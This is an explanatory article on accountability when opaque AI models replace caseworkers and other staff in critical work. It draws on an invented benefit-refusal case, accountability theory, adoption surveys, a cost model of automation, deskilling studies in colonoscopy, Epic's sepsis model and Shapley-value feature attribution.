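# Opaque AI systems in critical work: who is accountable when they replace people and fail

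## What do opacity and accountability mean here?

Accountability for AI systems concerns who must answer when an organisation hands a decision to software and the decision turns out wrong. Lawyers and scholars of government asked the same question about officials and employees long before computers. It has become harder to answer because organisations now give tasks that staff used to do, such as deciding benefit claims, screening job applicants or changing live computer systems, to models whose workings nobody can read. Many of these tasks are part of a *critical workflow*, meaning a chain of work in which an error can deprive someone of income, health, liberty, a job or an essential service. The organisation that puts a system to use in its own work is the *deployer*, and the company that builds or supplies it is the *vendor*.

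An invented case helps distinguish the terms. Joan Pryce works variable shifts in a warehouse and claims help with her rent from a city benefit office. Until last year, a caseworker read these claims. The office then cut the post and bought a neural network model that decides each claim from the form and payslips. Joan receives a one-sentence letter refusing her claim because her circumstances do not meet the scheme's conditions. She then falls two months behind on her rent.

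It is unclear who must explain the refusal to Joan, and none of the people involved can. The clerk sees only the word "refused" on a screen. The manager could order a new review of the claim, but she no longer employs anyone who does that work, and she does not know why the model refused it. The vendor's engineers could change the model, but they have no power over claims and cannot explain this refusal either. If the refusal was a mistake, it has already harmed Joan.

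### Rules, formulas and neural networks

The office could have automated the caseworker's job with much simpler software, such as a written rule or a scoring formula. For a written rule, a programmer types in a condition, such as "refuse if monthly income exceeds 1,800 dollars", and anyone can check Joan's payslip against it. A scoring formula assigns points to each fact about a claim, and the office refuses claims whose total falls below a threshold. Statisticians often work out the points from past cases, so a formula can come from data too, but every number in it still belongs to a named fact. If the formula deducts twelve points for irregular earnings, Joan's adviser can find that deduction and dispute it.

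A *neural network* is a long calculation made of many small steps of the same kind. Each step, called a unit, takes some numbers, multiplies each by a *weight*, adds up the products, and passes the sum through a simple fixed function, for instance one that turns negative results into zero:

h = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

Here the x's are the incoming numbers, the w's are the weights and b is another adjustable number. The results feed another layer of units, and so on until the network produces a final number, such as the probability of refusal. Nobody chooses the weights, which start out random. Engineers feed in a past claim whose outcome is on file, and a program compares the network's output with that outcome. For every weight, the program computes whether a slight increase would make the error larger or smaller, then shifts the weight a little in the direction that shrinks the error.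 It repeats this with other claims, and after a great many corrections the outputs match the recorded outcomes fairly well. Large language models, the networks behind ChatGPT and Claude, get most of their training this way, except that they are trained to predict the next fragment of a text and have billions of weights.

The network has learned to reproduce caseworkers' past decisions, which may differ from what the law requires. If caseworkers refused people with irregular payslips too readily, the network will probably do so too. Its reasons are also hard to recover, because no single weight stands for "irregular earnings". The network combines the facts of a case through many layers of sums, so the effect of each fact depends on all the others. An engineer who printed out every weight would still have no reason to give Joan. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal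 government* (2026), a study from a Washington think tank, draws the same contrast for public agencies: administrators can trace an odd result from a database query step by step, while the reasoning behind a suggestion to deny a benefit may be hard to explain or even to reproduce.

A system is *opaque*, then, if the people who use it or are affected by it cannot follow how it gets from input to output. Opacity therefore depends on who those people are as well as on how the system works. A scoring formula that a vendor keeps secret is opaque to Joan and to the clerk, even though the vendor's statisticians can read it easily. A large neural network is opaque to the statisticians too.

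### Accountability, cause, blame and liability

People often use "accountable" to praise an organisation as open and fair. In *Two Concepts of Accountability*, Bovens separates this virtue from accountability as a mechanism, an arrangement for making an actor answer for its conduct, which is what Joan needs. His earlier article on the institutions of the European Union, *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), gives the definition that most later writing on AI borrows. It defines *accountability* as a relationship between an actor and a forum in which the actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a superior, a court, an audit office, a parliament or a journalist.

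The actor first gives information and reasons, the forum questions them, and then the forum passes judgment. Scholars have disputed whether sanctions belong in the definition. Bovens holds that the possibility of sanctions does, since without it the actor is merely volunteering information. He prefers the milder word "consequences" because some effective forums, such as ombudsmen, often obtain redress without the power to punish anyone. He also doesn't accept transparency as a substitute for accountability. If the city put the model's code and error rates on its website, Joan could read them, but nobody would have to answer her.

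Suppose Joan takes the refusal to an appeals tribunal. This forum can summon the head of the benefit office, but the process breaks down almost at once because the head can report only that the model refused. The model cannot stand in for the head. In *No One to Blame*, Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) apply Bovens's definition to AI and point out that no one can sue a system, punish it or make it feel remorse. They also argue that some combinations of actors, systems and institutions leave nobody who could fill the actor's role, however hard anyone tries. Joan's case is less hopeless because the office has a head with authority over the scheme, though the head has no reason to give for the refusal.

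People often confuse three other ideas with this one. Suppose auditors rerun Joan's claim with altered payslips and find that the problem was her employer putting five weeks' pay on one slip. When they cut it to four, the claim goes through.

*Causal responsibility* covers everyone and everything without which the refusal would not have happened. The payroll clerk who issued the slip is a cause, and so are the vendor's engineers, the manager who bought the model, and the model itself. Being a cause does not by itself imply fault, since even a flat tyre can be a cause.

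*Moral blame* also requires someone who knew or should have known what might happen, and who could have acted otherwise. The payroll clerk is clearly not to blame, but the manager may be if her staff had warned her about shift workers' payslips and she cut the post anyway. If everyone acted reasonably, perhaps no one is to blame. Philosophers call this possibility the responsibility gap.

*Liability* is a legal duty to pay compensation or accept a penalty, and it can exist without moral blame. A statute might require the office to compensate Joan for her losses even if nobody was careless. Liability can also be missing where one would expect it. The vendor's contract may let it keep its fee and disclaim responsibility for the loss, a pattern that Nguyen and colleagues, drawing on earlier work, call ownership without liability.

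Liability and accountability don't always occur together. The office's insurer might pay Joan on condition that she drops her complaint, which would settle the liability without anyone explaining anything. Or a council committee might question the manager in public and force her to resign, while Joan gets nothing. A lawsuit can provide both, since Bovens counts civil remedies among the possible consequences, but only if the court hears an explanation as well as ordering a payment.

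### Three ways to divide the work

So far the model has acted by itself, but a deployer can also keep a person involved. The model can *advise*, in which case a caseworker reads the claim, sees a recommendation and makes the decision. It can *decide unless someone objects*, so that the letters go out at five o'clock and a supervisor can stop any of them before then. Or it can *decide alone*, as it did with Joan's refusal, and a person comes in only if the claimant appeals. RAND's *Your New Teammate Is a Machine. Are You Ready?* (2025), a commentary from an American research institute, uses the common labels for the arrangements that keep a person involved. A human "in the loop" approves decisions, and a human "on the loop" supervises and can intervene.

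The choice changes what a forum can ask about. If the model advises, a caseworker has made a decision about Joan and can be asked for reasons. A supervisor who could have objected answers only for failing to stop one letter among perhaps hundreds. If the model decides alone, the forum can ask only about earlier conduct, such as the purchase, the testing and the cut to the caseworker's post. People made those decisions for thousands of claims together, whereas Joan is asking about her own.

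*AI agents*, models that take actions in other software, make this harder to keep track of, since one may carry out many steps before anyone looks. (A legal agent is something else, a person or firm that acts on another's behalf.)

Deployers also have reasons to describe an AI system's decision as advice. US federal agencies must give information about testing, monitoring and appeals for any AI use that counts as "high-impact", meaning that its output is the principal basis for an outcome. Brookings compared the agencies' 2024 and 2025 AI inventories and found 32 uses that had been downgraded from the stricter category. For more than half of them, the agency said that the output was not the principal basis for a decision. Some of those descriptions may be accurate, but a claimant can't easily check them.

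### How common is this?

Published adoption rates range from about a fifth to nine tenths because the surveys count different things. The U.S. Census Bureau asks firms whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. Until November 2025 it asked only about "producing goods or services"; since then the question has covered any business function, according to the bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Tran, 2026) reports the Census figure for the end of July. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, also weights the answers by employment, so that a firm with a thousand workers counts for more than a firm with three. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, adds a survey of workers and another of senior executives. *The state of AI in 2026*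 (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey by the consultancy McKinsey of 1,719 people, at least 654 of them top executives.

| What the figure counts | When | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| US firms that use AI in any business function | End of July 2026 | 22% | Tran |
| The same, weighted by employment | Nov 2025 to Jan 2026 | 32% | *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* |
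| US workers who use generative AI at work | Nov 2025 | 41% | Allen |
| US labour force at firms that have adopted AI, on executives' answers | Nov 2025 | 78% | Allen |
| Respondents whose organisation regularly uses AI in at least one function | May to June 2026 | 89% | Tinkoff and colleagues |
| Respondents at organisations with revenue above $1 billion that are scaling up AI agents | May to June 2026 | 40% | Tinkoff and colleagues |

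Allen attributes most of the spread to who is in the sample and whether the survey counts firms or workers. These differences surely explain part of it, since most American firms are tiny and the large ones use AI most. But weighting by employment raises the Census figure only from 18 to 32 percent, while the executives' figure for roughly the same months, weighted the same way, is 78 percent. So the wording of the question and who answers it probably matter a good deal too. *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) likewise attributes an older gap between worker surveys and the Census survey mostly to measurement.

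None of these figures is a count of critical workflows. The closest government equivalent is the US federal inventory, which lists about 3,600 uses of AI for 2025. Of these, 1,818 are in operation or on trial, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). Brookings counts 445 high-impact uses in the inventory and finds that more than 85 percent of those already deployed lack some of the required information on how the agency limits the risks.

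*2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis* (Humphreys, 2025) summarises what 93 American health insurers told state regulators. For individual policies, 52 companies reported using AI in approving requests for prior authorisation (the insurer's consent before treatment), and 9 reported using it in denying them. Twenty answers, which may overlap with these, concerned deciding who is eligible for a benefit, but that count includes companies that were only planning or exploring this use.

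Cuts like the one to the caseworker's post, which began Joan's trouble, still look uncommon. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* finds that 66 percent of users rely on AI only to support tasks that people do, and that 2 percent of firms report a fall in employment because of it. McKinsey's figure is higher, with 14 percent of respondents at organisations that use AI saying it contributed to a smaller workforce over the past year. McKinsey also found that 39 percent expect a decline in the coming year, but such forecasts have a poor record. A year earlier, 32 percent expected one, more than twice the 14 percent who then reported it.

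### Failures without neural networks

These surveys define "AI" broadly. Tran notes that the Census term covers kinds of machine learning and voice recognition that businesses have used for a decade or more, and the insurance regulators deliberately included simple statistical models similar to the scoring formula described above. The adoption rates therefore don't measure how many opaque systems are in use.

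The same caution applies to the best-known disasters, many of which involved no neural network. Australia's Robodebt scheme raised debts against welfare recipients by spreading a year's income evenly over fortnights, which is simple arithmetic. The British Post Office prosecuted the people who ran its branches based on figures from Horizon, an ordinary but faulty accounting system.

Both systems belong in this account because they were opaque in the sense defined above, since the people they harmed could not see how the figures against them were calculated. They also allow a rough test of how much it helps to make a system readable. Robodebt's method fitted on a sheet of paper, and officials still kept using it for years. If a city replaced Joan's neural network with a written rule, her refusal would be easier to explain, but the city would still have to employ someone with the time to read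 her appeal and the power to reverse the decision.

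## What is lost when a model replaces a worker?

The city bought the model to make the same decisions as the caseworker who used to read claims like Joan's, but for less money. The caseworker also did work that nobody counted. Joan was refused because her payslip covered five weeks instead of four. A caseworker who knew her employer would probably have noticed this, worked out the four-week figure and approved the claim within minutes.

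### What the caseworker did

Software can catch some unusual claims. Engineers can set a model to refer any claim that looks unlike its training data to a person, and a model doesn't tire. But someone has to decide beforehand what counts as unusual, and they may not have thought of five-week payslips. In *The Human-AI Substitution Principle*, a mathematical account of when an organisation should give a task to a machine, Banerjee and Singh (2026) also write that AI systems may process routine information more efficiently than people but still fail on exceptions outside their training.

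A caseworker can use discretion, such as overlooking a late form when the claimant was in hospital, if the scheme allows it. A language model can also read the hospital letter and recommend leniency, often sensibly, but it has no authority of its own. The office must therefore decide how much leeway to give the model and answer for that choice.

A clerk could also refuse an instruction. If a manager told twenty clerks to reject every claim with irregular earnings, any of them might ask for the order in writing, go to the union or call a journalist. A model may refuse too, since vendors train language models to decline some requests. But the manager can reword the request or buy another model, and unless someone has set up a way to report the refusal, nobody outside the office will learn of it.

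If Joan asked why she had been refused, the caseworker could tell her what the decision was based on and answer further questions. People don't always explain their own decisions accurately, but a colleague could at least check the caseworker's explanation against the file. A language model can also write a fluent explanation, but that explanation may have little to do with the calculation that produced the refusal.

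The caseworker also remembered how the work was done, including which employers issued strange payslips, and she taught new colleagues. A trained network stores something comparable in its weights. Engineers can copy the weights exactly, which is an advantage over a person who retires. But a new employee can't learn the job by reading them, and in Joan's city the vendor owns them.

A model can't be sanctioned the way the worker it replaces could be. Her manager could discipline her and she could lose her job, which gave her a personal reason to take care.

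The office may not have worked well before the model replaced its staff. A caseworker with eighty claims to finish may miss mistakes, and one who fears for her job may carry out a bad order without objecting. The city's loss from cutting the post depends on how often staff caught mistakes and objected to bad orders, and few offices keep records of either.

### When does replacement pay?

Banerjee and Singh compare the cost of a person and a machine for a single task. For a front-line worker the cost per year is

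C = W + ½ · a · D · μ

where W is the lowest wage for the role, a is the price of extra skill, D is the number of management layers and μ is the worker's skill. They include D because, in their account, deeper organisations demand more skill at every level and pay for it. For an AI system the cost is

C′ = T/n + M + ½ · a′ · D · μ′

where T is the one-off cost of training, n is the number of places that share it, M is the running cost, a′ is the price of extra capability and μ′ is the system's capability. Each side then gets a penalty for risk, R for the person and R′ for the machine, multiplied by λ, the organisation's sensitivity to risk. The organisation should replace the worker if

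C′ + λR′ < C + λR

This inequality is the Human-AI Substitution Principle. On its own it is a tautology, that the cheaper option is cheaper, so the argument depends on the assumptions about cost. Banerjee and Singh assume that extra capability costs no more in a machine than extra skill does in a person (a′ ≤ a), that the training cost per use approaches zero as more organisations share a system, and that management costs rise no faster with depth for machines than for people. They offer evidence for each assumption but call them premises, which may fail in a particular organisation. They also treat each task as separable from the rest and leave out office politics and workers' resistance.

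Accountability enters through R′, a weighted sum of reliability risk (errors), compliance risk (legal exposure) and reputational risk (public anger). Banerjee and Singh argue that all three are higher when a machine does a job for which somebody must answer, because nobody can sanction a machine. The resulting penalty can outweigh the machine's lower running cost, so that a person keeps the job. They therefore see accountability as a parameter of rational design rather than an obstacle to it.

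Their worked example, a professional services firm of 341 people, shows how much depends on that parameter. An analyst of ordinary skill costs $94,000 a year plus $7,500 for risk. The AI system costs about $11,000 plus $30,000 for risk, so the firm should replace the analyst. Banerjee and Singh relate the wages and running costs to published research and data, but they assume the machine's risk is $20,000, then multiply it by λ = 1.5 to get the $30,000. If the assumed risk were a little over $60,000 instead, the analyst would keep the job. They suggest ways to estimate such risks, from audits to surveys of managers, but have not carried them out.

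They also use the example to suggest that middle managers may be the most exposed to replacement. Replacing senior staff would save the most, but their posts carry so much accountability that replacing them is less feasible. This result again depends on scores they chose as an illustration, 1.00 for the feasibility of replacing a middle manager and 0.25 for the chief executive. If they are right, firms will remove the managers who know both the policy and the cases, and a forum that wants an explanation will have to ask an executive who knows only the policy.

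A deeper problem with treating accountability as a risk to the organisation is that the penalty includes only harm that comes back to it, as a fine, a lawsuit or lost custom. If Joan never complains, the penalty leaves out her two months of arrears.

Suppose a worker costs a firm $10 a case and gets 1 percent of cases wrong, while a model costs $1 a case and gets 3 percent wrong. Each error does $600 of harm to somebody. The worker's errors cost an average of $6 a case and the model's cost $18, so the full cost is $16 a case with the worker and $19 with the model. If everyone's losses count, the firm should keep the worker.

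The firm, however, counts only the share of the harm it bears. If that share is s, the firm pays 10 + 6s with the worker and 1 + 18s with the model. The model is cheaper for the firm when 12s is less than 9, which happens when the firm bears less than 75 percent of the harm.

| Share of harm the firm bears | Firm's cost per case with the worker | Firm's cost per case with the model | Cheaper for the firm |
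|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $16.00 | $19.00 | Worker |
| 75% | $14.50 | $14.50 | Equal |
| 50% | $13.00 | $10.00 | Model |
| 0% | $10.00 | $1.00 | Model |

At a share of 50 percent and 100,000 cases a year, switching saves the firm $300,000, but it also causes 2,000 more errors, which cost customers and others outside the firm another $600,000. This can happen even if nobody in the firm is careless or malicious and every manager does the sums correctly.

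The example doesn't show that a firm should always keep the more accurate worker. If the model erred in 2 percent of cases, its full cost would be $13, and replacement would save money overall despite doubling the errors. The people harmed by the extra errors would still have a claim to compensation, but the savings could pay for it.

Joan's benefit office may gain from its own mistake. If it wrongly refuses to pay her rent and she doesn't appeal, it keeps the money. Liability rules, appeal rights and public scrutiny make the office bear more of the losses its mistakes cause, so they affect whether it cuts the caseworker's post.

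Banerjee and Singh advise organisations to lower their risk by making systems easier to audit, settling liability with regulators and communicating openly. These steps would all help Joan. But a firm can also lower its legal and reputational risk by making errors harder to trace or by writing contracts that shift the loss to customers, and in the inequality, these reductions count just as much in favour of replacing the worker.

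Banerjee and Singh also assume that a completed task has the same benefit whoever does it. They use this assumption to show that minimising cost is the same as maximising value. But a caseworker who reports that one employer's payslips all cover five weeks prevents errors in many other claims, and a comparison of cost per case will leave out that benefit.

### The ironies of automation

Most organisations that automate a critical workflow expect to keep a few people to watch the system and take over when it fails. Engineers ran into the difficulty with this plan decades before neural networks came into offices. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) examined chemical plants, power stations and aircraft cockpits, where conventional control systems had taken over routine operation. She observed that designers who think people are unreliable automate whatever they can and leave the operator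 with the tasks they could not automate. These tasks are an arbitrary collection and tend to be the hardest ones.

The operator's first duty is to monitor. Studies of vigilance had found that even a highly motivated person can't keep watching a display on which little happens for more than about half an hour. Managers sometimes made operators keep a written log to hold their attention, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. If the system decides faster than a person can and weighs more factors, the operator has no way to check its decisions as they come and can judge only whether they look acceptable. Bainbridge called this an impossible task. (The habit of accepting automated output too readily now has a name, automation bias.)

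The second duty is to take over, which requires skills that fade without use. An experienced operator brings a process smoothly to a new level with a few actions, while a novice repeatedly overshoots and corrects. After months of watching, the experienced operator may perform like the novice. She usually takes over because something has already gone wrong, when she needs more skill than usual.

Taking over also requires knowing what has been happening. Operators who ran a plant by hand came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone called in by an alarm starts without that feel. In Joan's office, a manager who had to decide claims herself would face a backlog of files that nobody had read.

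Bainbridge also reported a worry that automated plants were relying on the skills of people who had once run them by hand. Their successors would never have run a plant by hand and could not be expected to have those skills. Classroom teaching would not make up for this, because such knowledge develops only through using it and seeing the results. An office that automates its simple claims has the same problem, since juniors usually learn by handling them.

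She proposed expensive remedies, such as having operators run the process by hand for part of each shift or practise on simulators. She thought the most reliable systems might need the most spending on training, because people so rarely got to intervene. She also proposed that if someone must check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should work by methods and at a speed that the person can follow, even when this is less efficient. A neural network with billions of weights can't meet that condition.

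The paper's reasoning is based on earlier research, and it reports no new experiment. Its argument about fading skills can now be tested in medicine, where doctors work with AI on some days and without it on others.

### Do doctors lose the skill?

In a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas, which can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an image-recognition system in late 2021. The system marks suspected growths on the screen and the doctor decides what to do, so it advises doctors rather than replacing them. As part of a trial, the centres switched the system on or off by date, so the researchers could compare how the same doctors performed without it before and after they had begun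 using it.

The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the three months before the system arrived, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 examinations. Over about three months afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4 percent of the 648 examinations they did without it, a drop of 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31 percent lower. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who grow used to the system become less focused and feel less responsible when they work without it.

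The study was observational, and something else may have changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations rose from 795 before the AI system was introduced to 1,382 afterwards, including those done with AI. Doctors may have hurried because they had more patients, and the researchers could not rule this out because they had no data on how long each inspection took. Detection rates fell most at the two centres where they had started highest, as would be expected if those rates had been high partly by chance. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more worrying kind, did not change.

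Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, also warned against concluding that AI alone had caused the decline, in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025). A review of AI and clinical reasoning, *Augmentation or erosion?*, found direct evidence of deskilling only in this one study.

A Norwegian trial has since failed to find the effect. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had a similar system, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 percent of examinations before, 26.7 percent with the system and 27.2 percent afterwards, and none of these differences was statistically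 significant. The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9 to 39.5 percent while they had the system. Their rate afterwards was 36.3 percent, but once the researchers adjusted for the mix of patients, it was no different from the start.

These results can be partly reconciled. The Polish doctors still had the system on other days and may have relaxed on days without it, whereas the Norwegians had lost it and knew they had to manage alone. The Norwegian result for experienced doctors is also compatible with a moderate loss of skill, since its confidence interval runs from a 24 percent fall in the odds to a 12 percent rise. It is therefore plausible but unproven that people lose skill when they keep working with a model, but an organisation that dismisses them loses their skill in any case.

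### Why replacement is hard to undo

Banerjee and Singh prove what they call the irreversibility of automation. Once a machine is cheaper than a worker after allowing for risk, and as long as its costs only fall, the organisation never goes back to the worker. But they assume that switching costs nothing. Under that assumption, an office that discovered a serious fault in its model could rehire its caseworkers immediately. In real offices, replacement is hard to undo because switching is expensive.

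Staff who leave find other work and take their knowledge of unusual cases with them. An agency that automates and cuts staff at the same time, as Michigan's unemployment agency did, has fewer people to handle complaints if the system is wrong. Recruiting replacements can take months and training them longer, and the people who would have trained them may have left too. In the meantime, the agency has to either keep using a model it doesn't trust or let undecided claims pile up.

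The office may not be able to keep the old model either. Vendors change and withdraw models on their own timetable, and a new version that is more accurate on average may get some claims wrong that the old one got right. If the vendor withdraws the model that refused Joan's claim before her appeal comes up, auditors can't rerun the claim on that model with a four-week payslip and can test only its successor.

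AI is cheap in Banerjee and Singh's equations because many organisations share one system, but sharing also concentrates the system's mistakes on the same people. Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject one suitable applicant in five. If they use ten different recruiters whose mistakes are independent, a suitable applicant who applies to all ten has about a one in ten million chance of being rejected by every one. If they all buy the same model, and it reads a CV the same way each time, that chance is one in five. Suitable applicants receive an average of two wrongful rejections in both cases, but with the shared model, one in five is rejected by all ten employers and the rest by none.

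The true gap is surely smaller than in the example, because real recruiters share prejudices, so their mistakes are not independent, and employers can configure the same model differently. Computer scientists call the general problem *algorithmic monoculture*, after farms that grow a single crop. Monoculture also makes errors harder to notice. When cities decide differently, an adviser can point to a neighboring one that approved the same kind of claim, but if both use the same model, its mistake looks like the normal answer.

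### Companies that brought people back

Some companies have reversed course in time to keep their workers. In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced it would cut dozens of customer-service jobs after introducing a voice bot to answer calls. The Finance Sector Union disputed that the bot had reduced the work, said call volumes were rising, and took the matter to the national workplace tribunal. In August the bank withdrew the cuts, apologised and acknowledged that it had misjudged whether it still needed the roles. It could reverse the decision fairly easily because only weeks had passed and it could ask the same people to stay. The workers also had a union that could demand the bank's reasons, whereas Joan and most bank customers have no organisation to do that for them.

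In 2024 Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced that an assistant built on OpenAI's language models was doing the work of hundreds of customer-service staff. In 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that too much focus on cost had lowered the quality of service, and the company began recruiting people so that customers could always reach a human. Klarna kept the assistant for routine enquiries.

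Two well-publicised cases don't show how often companies rehire. Orgvue surveyed business leaders in 2025, and many of those who had made people redundant because of AI said they had made some wrong decisions. But leaders who regret a redundancy may not reverse it, and Orgvue has an interest in the finding because it sells workforce-planning software meant to prevent such mistakes. Researchers could get a better measure by tracking the posts that were cut through company payrolls and counting how many came back.

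The Census and McKinsey surveys suggest that replacement is still uncommon, but neither separates cuts that worked from cuts that didn't. Successful replacements probably attract less attention than reversals, since few companies announce that a service still works. But a replacement can also look successful because the people it harms don't complain, or because no staff are left to read their complaints.

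For some tasks a machine is clearly the better choice. Bainbridge, despite her doubts about automation, held that when a plant such as a pressurised water reactor can fail within seconds, no operator can react in time, so the response must be automatic. She added that nobody should build the plant if designers can't make that response reliable and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

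## Why can the decision not be explained?

Auditors traced the refusal of Joan's claim to the five-week payslip by changing the claim and running it again. They learned which fact had made the difference, but not how the model got from that fact to a refusal. Most claimants have no auditors, so they ask the office for a reason. Whether anyone there can give one depends on what makes the system opaque.

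### Secrecy, missing knowledge and scale

In 2016 Jenna Burrell, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, distinguished three sources of opacity in algorithms. A company or government may keep a system secret. The people who deal with it may lack the technical knowledge to read it. Or a system produced by machine learning may be so large and complex that even an expert with full access cannot follow it.

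The remedy depends on why the decision cannot be explained. If the system is secret, its owner can disclose it. Where publishing it would help people cheat, as the Dutch government argued about a risk model for welfare fraud, the owner can show it to an auditor in confidence. If people lack the knowledge to understand the system, they need training or an adviser who can read it on the claimant's behalf. Neither disclosure nor expertise helps much if the model is too large to follow, so the office must either choose a simpler one or rely on methods that probe the large one.

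Three obstacles prevent anyone from explaining Joan's refusal. The vendor keeps its weights private, the clerk couldn't interpret them anyway, and the vendor's own engineers can't trace the decision through them. If the city persuaded the vendor to disclose the weights, that would remove only the first obstacle.

### A secret formula in hospitals

Secrecy was the main obstacle to explaining the sepsis model made by Epic Systems, an American hospital records software company. Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that can kill within days, and early treatment saves lives. The model gave each patient a risk score every 15 minutes, and a high score alerted staff, who decided what to do. The first version, released in 2018, used a form of logistic regression, a scoring formula that converts its total into a probability, rather than a neural network. A statistician could have read the formula,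 but Epic did not publish it.

Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model before outsiders had properly measured its performance. Epic had developed and tested it on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Epic reported an *area under the curve* of 0.76 to 0.83. This is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't, so guessing would give 0.5. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, a 2021 study by University of Michigan researchers, found an area of 0.63 across 38,455 stays at their own hospital. The model raised an alert in 18 percent of stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis. Other outside tests ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, according to *Patient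 Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes much of the gap to how each side defined sepsis. Epic had counted cases that hospitals billed as sepsis and dated the onset from when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of the federal health agencies and left out alerts that came after a clinician had already intervened, when a warning is of little use. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong on its own definition.

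The formula also took antibiotics as an input, so a high score could partly reflect what a doctor already suspected. Outsiders might have spotted this sooner if they had seen the formula, but they could measure how well the model worked without it. The Michigan team did this by comparing scores with what happened to the patients, and every hospital that used the model had the same kinds of data. So secrecy explains only part of the delay, and the rest came from hospitals adopting the model without such a test.

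Epic released a second version in 2022, built from gradient-boosted trees. Each tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about the patient, and the program adds trees one at a time to correct the remaining errors. A person can read a single tree, but the score combines many, so this version is harder to follow than the first, even for someone who has the file. However, *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports that Epic gives customers full details of how it developed the model.

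Outside testing again came after adoption. By August 2025 Epic counted 731 hospitals using the new version, and more than 100 health organisations still used the old one. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), published in February 2026, was the first independent test across several health systems and covered 227,091 hospital encounters. The model's area under the curve ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 across the health systems. When the researchers set the alert level to catch 60 percent of sepsis cases, 13 to 26 percent of flagged encounters involved sepsis.

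Dutta and colleagues did the test in a better order, before their hospital group, Mass General Brigham, considered using the new version's scores. The group ran the new version on 198,494 encounters and hid the scores from clinicians. The area under the curve ranged from 0.85 to 0.94 across three definitions of sepsis. A 2021 editorial, which Fierce Healthcare quoted, had warned that more complex models might create "insurmountable barriers" to such local tests. That warning now looks too pessimistic, at least for hospitals with their own data scientists.

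These tests measure how often a model is right across thousands of patients. A nurse who wants to know why one patient has a score of 60 needs a different method.

### Dividing up a score

*Feature attribution* takes a single output and gives each input a share of it. The best-known version uses Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley devised in game theory to divide a group's winnings fairly among its members. Lundberg and Lee applied them to machine learning in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). The share of fact i is

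φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of facts, S is any set of facts that leaves out i, |S| is the size of that set, and v(S) is the model's score when it has only the facts in S. The sum runs over every such set. The first bracket is the proportion of all possible orders of the facts in which exactly those in S come before i. The second is the change in the score when fact i is added to S. The formula therefore gives the average change in the score when fact i is added, taken over every possible order of adding the facts.

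Suppose a benefit office uses a model that scores claims for fraud, and two facts about a claimant stand out.

| Facts the model has | Fraud score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.10 |
| Income mismatch only | 0.30 |
| Recent address change only | 0.20 |
| Both | 0.70 |

If the income mismatch comes first, it raises the score from 0.10 to 0.30, a rise of 0.20. If it comes second, it raises the score from 0.20 to 0.70, a rise of 0.50. Its share is the average of the two rises, 0.35. The address change adds 0.10 if it comes first and 0.40 if it comes second, so its share is 0.25. The two shares add up to 0.60, the difference between the baseline of 0.10 and the final score of 0.70.

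*A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words* (2025) describes three properties that make Shapley values attractive. The shares add up to the output, a missing fact gets no share, and a fact's share never falls when a change to the model leaves that fact's contribution the same or increases it. No other method that divides an output by addition has all three. Shapley values can also help an auditor decide where to start asking questions, for example if address changes account for a large share of the score in thousands of claims.

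The claimant learns less from these shares. On their own, the two facts add 0.20 and 0.10 to her score. The other 0.30 is added only when both are present, and the formula splits it evenly between them, so the shares don't show that half of the increase comes from the combination. Suppose the office investigates everyone with a score of at least 0.40, and the claimant proves that the address change was a clerical error. Subtracting its share of 0.25 from her score of 0.70 gives 0.45, which suggests that the office would still investigate her. The table shows that her score would fall to 0.30, so the office would not investigate her.

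The shares also don't show that the score is justified. The formula takes 0.70 as given and divides it up, and would do the same if the model had learned to raise people's scores merely for moving house. It also doesn't check whether the facts are true. If a clerk had matched the claimant with a stranger's tax file, the mismatch would still get 0.35.

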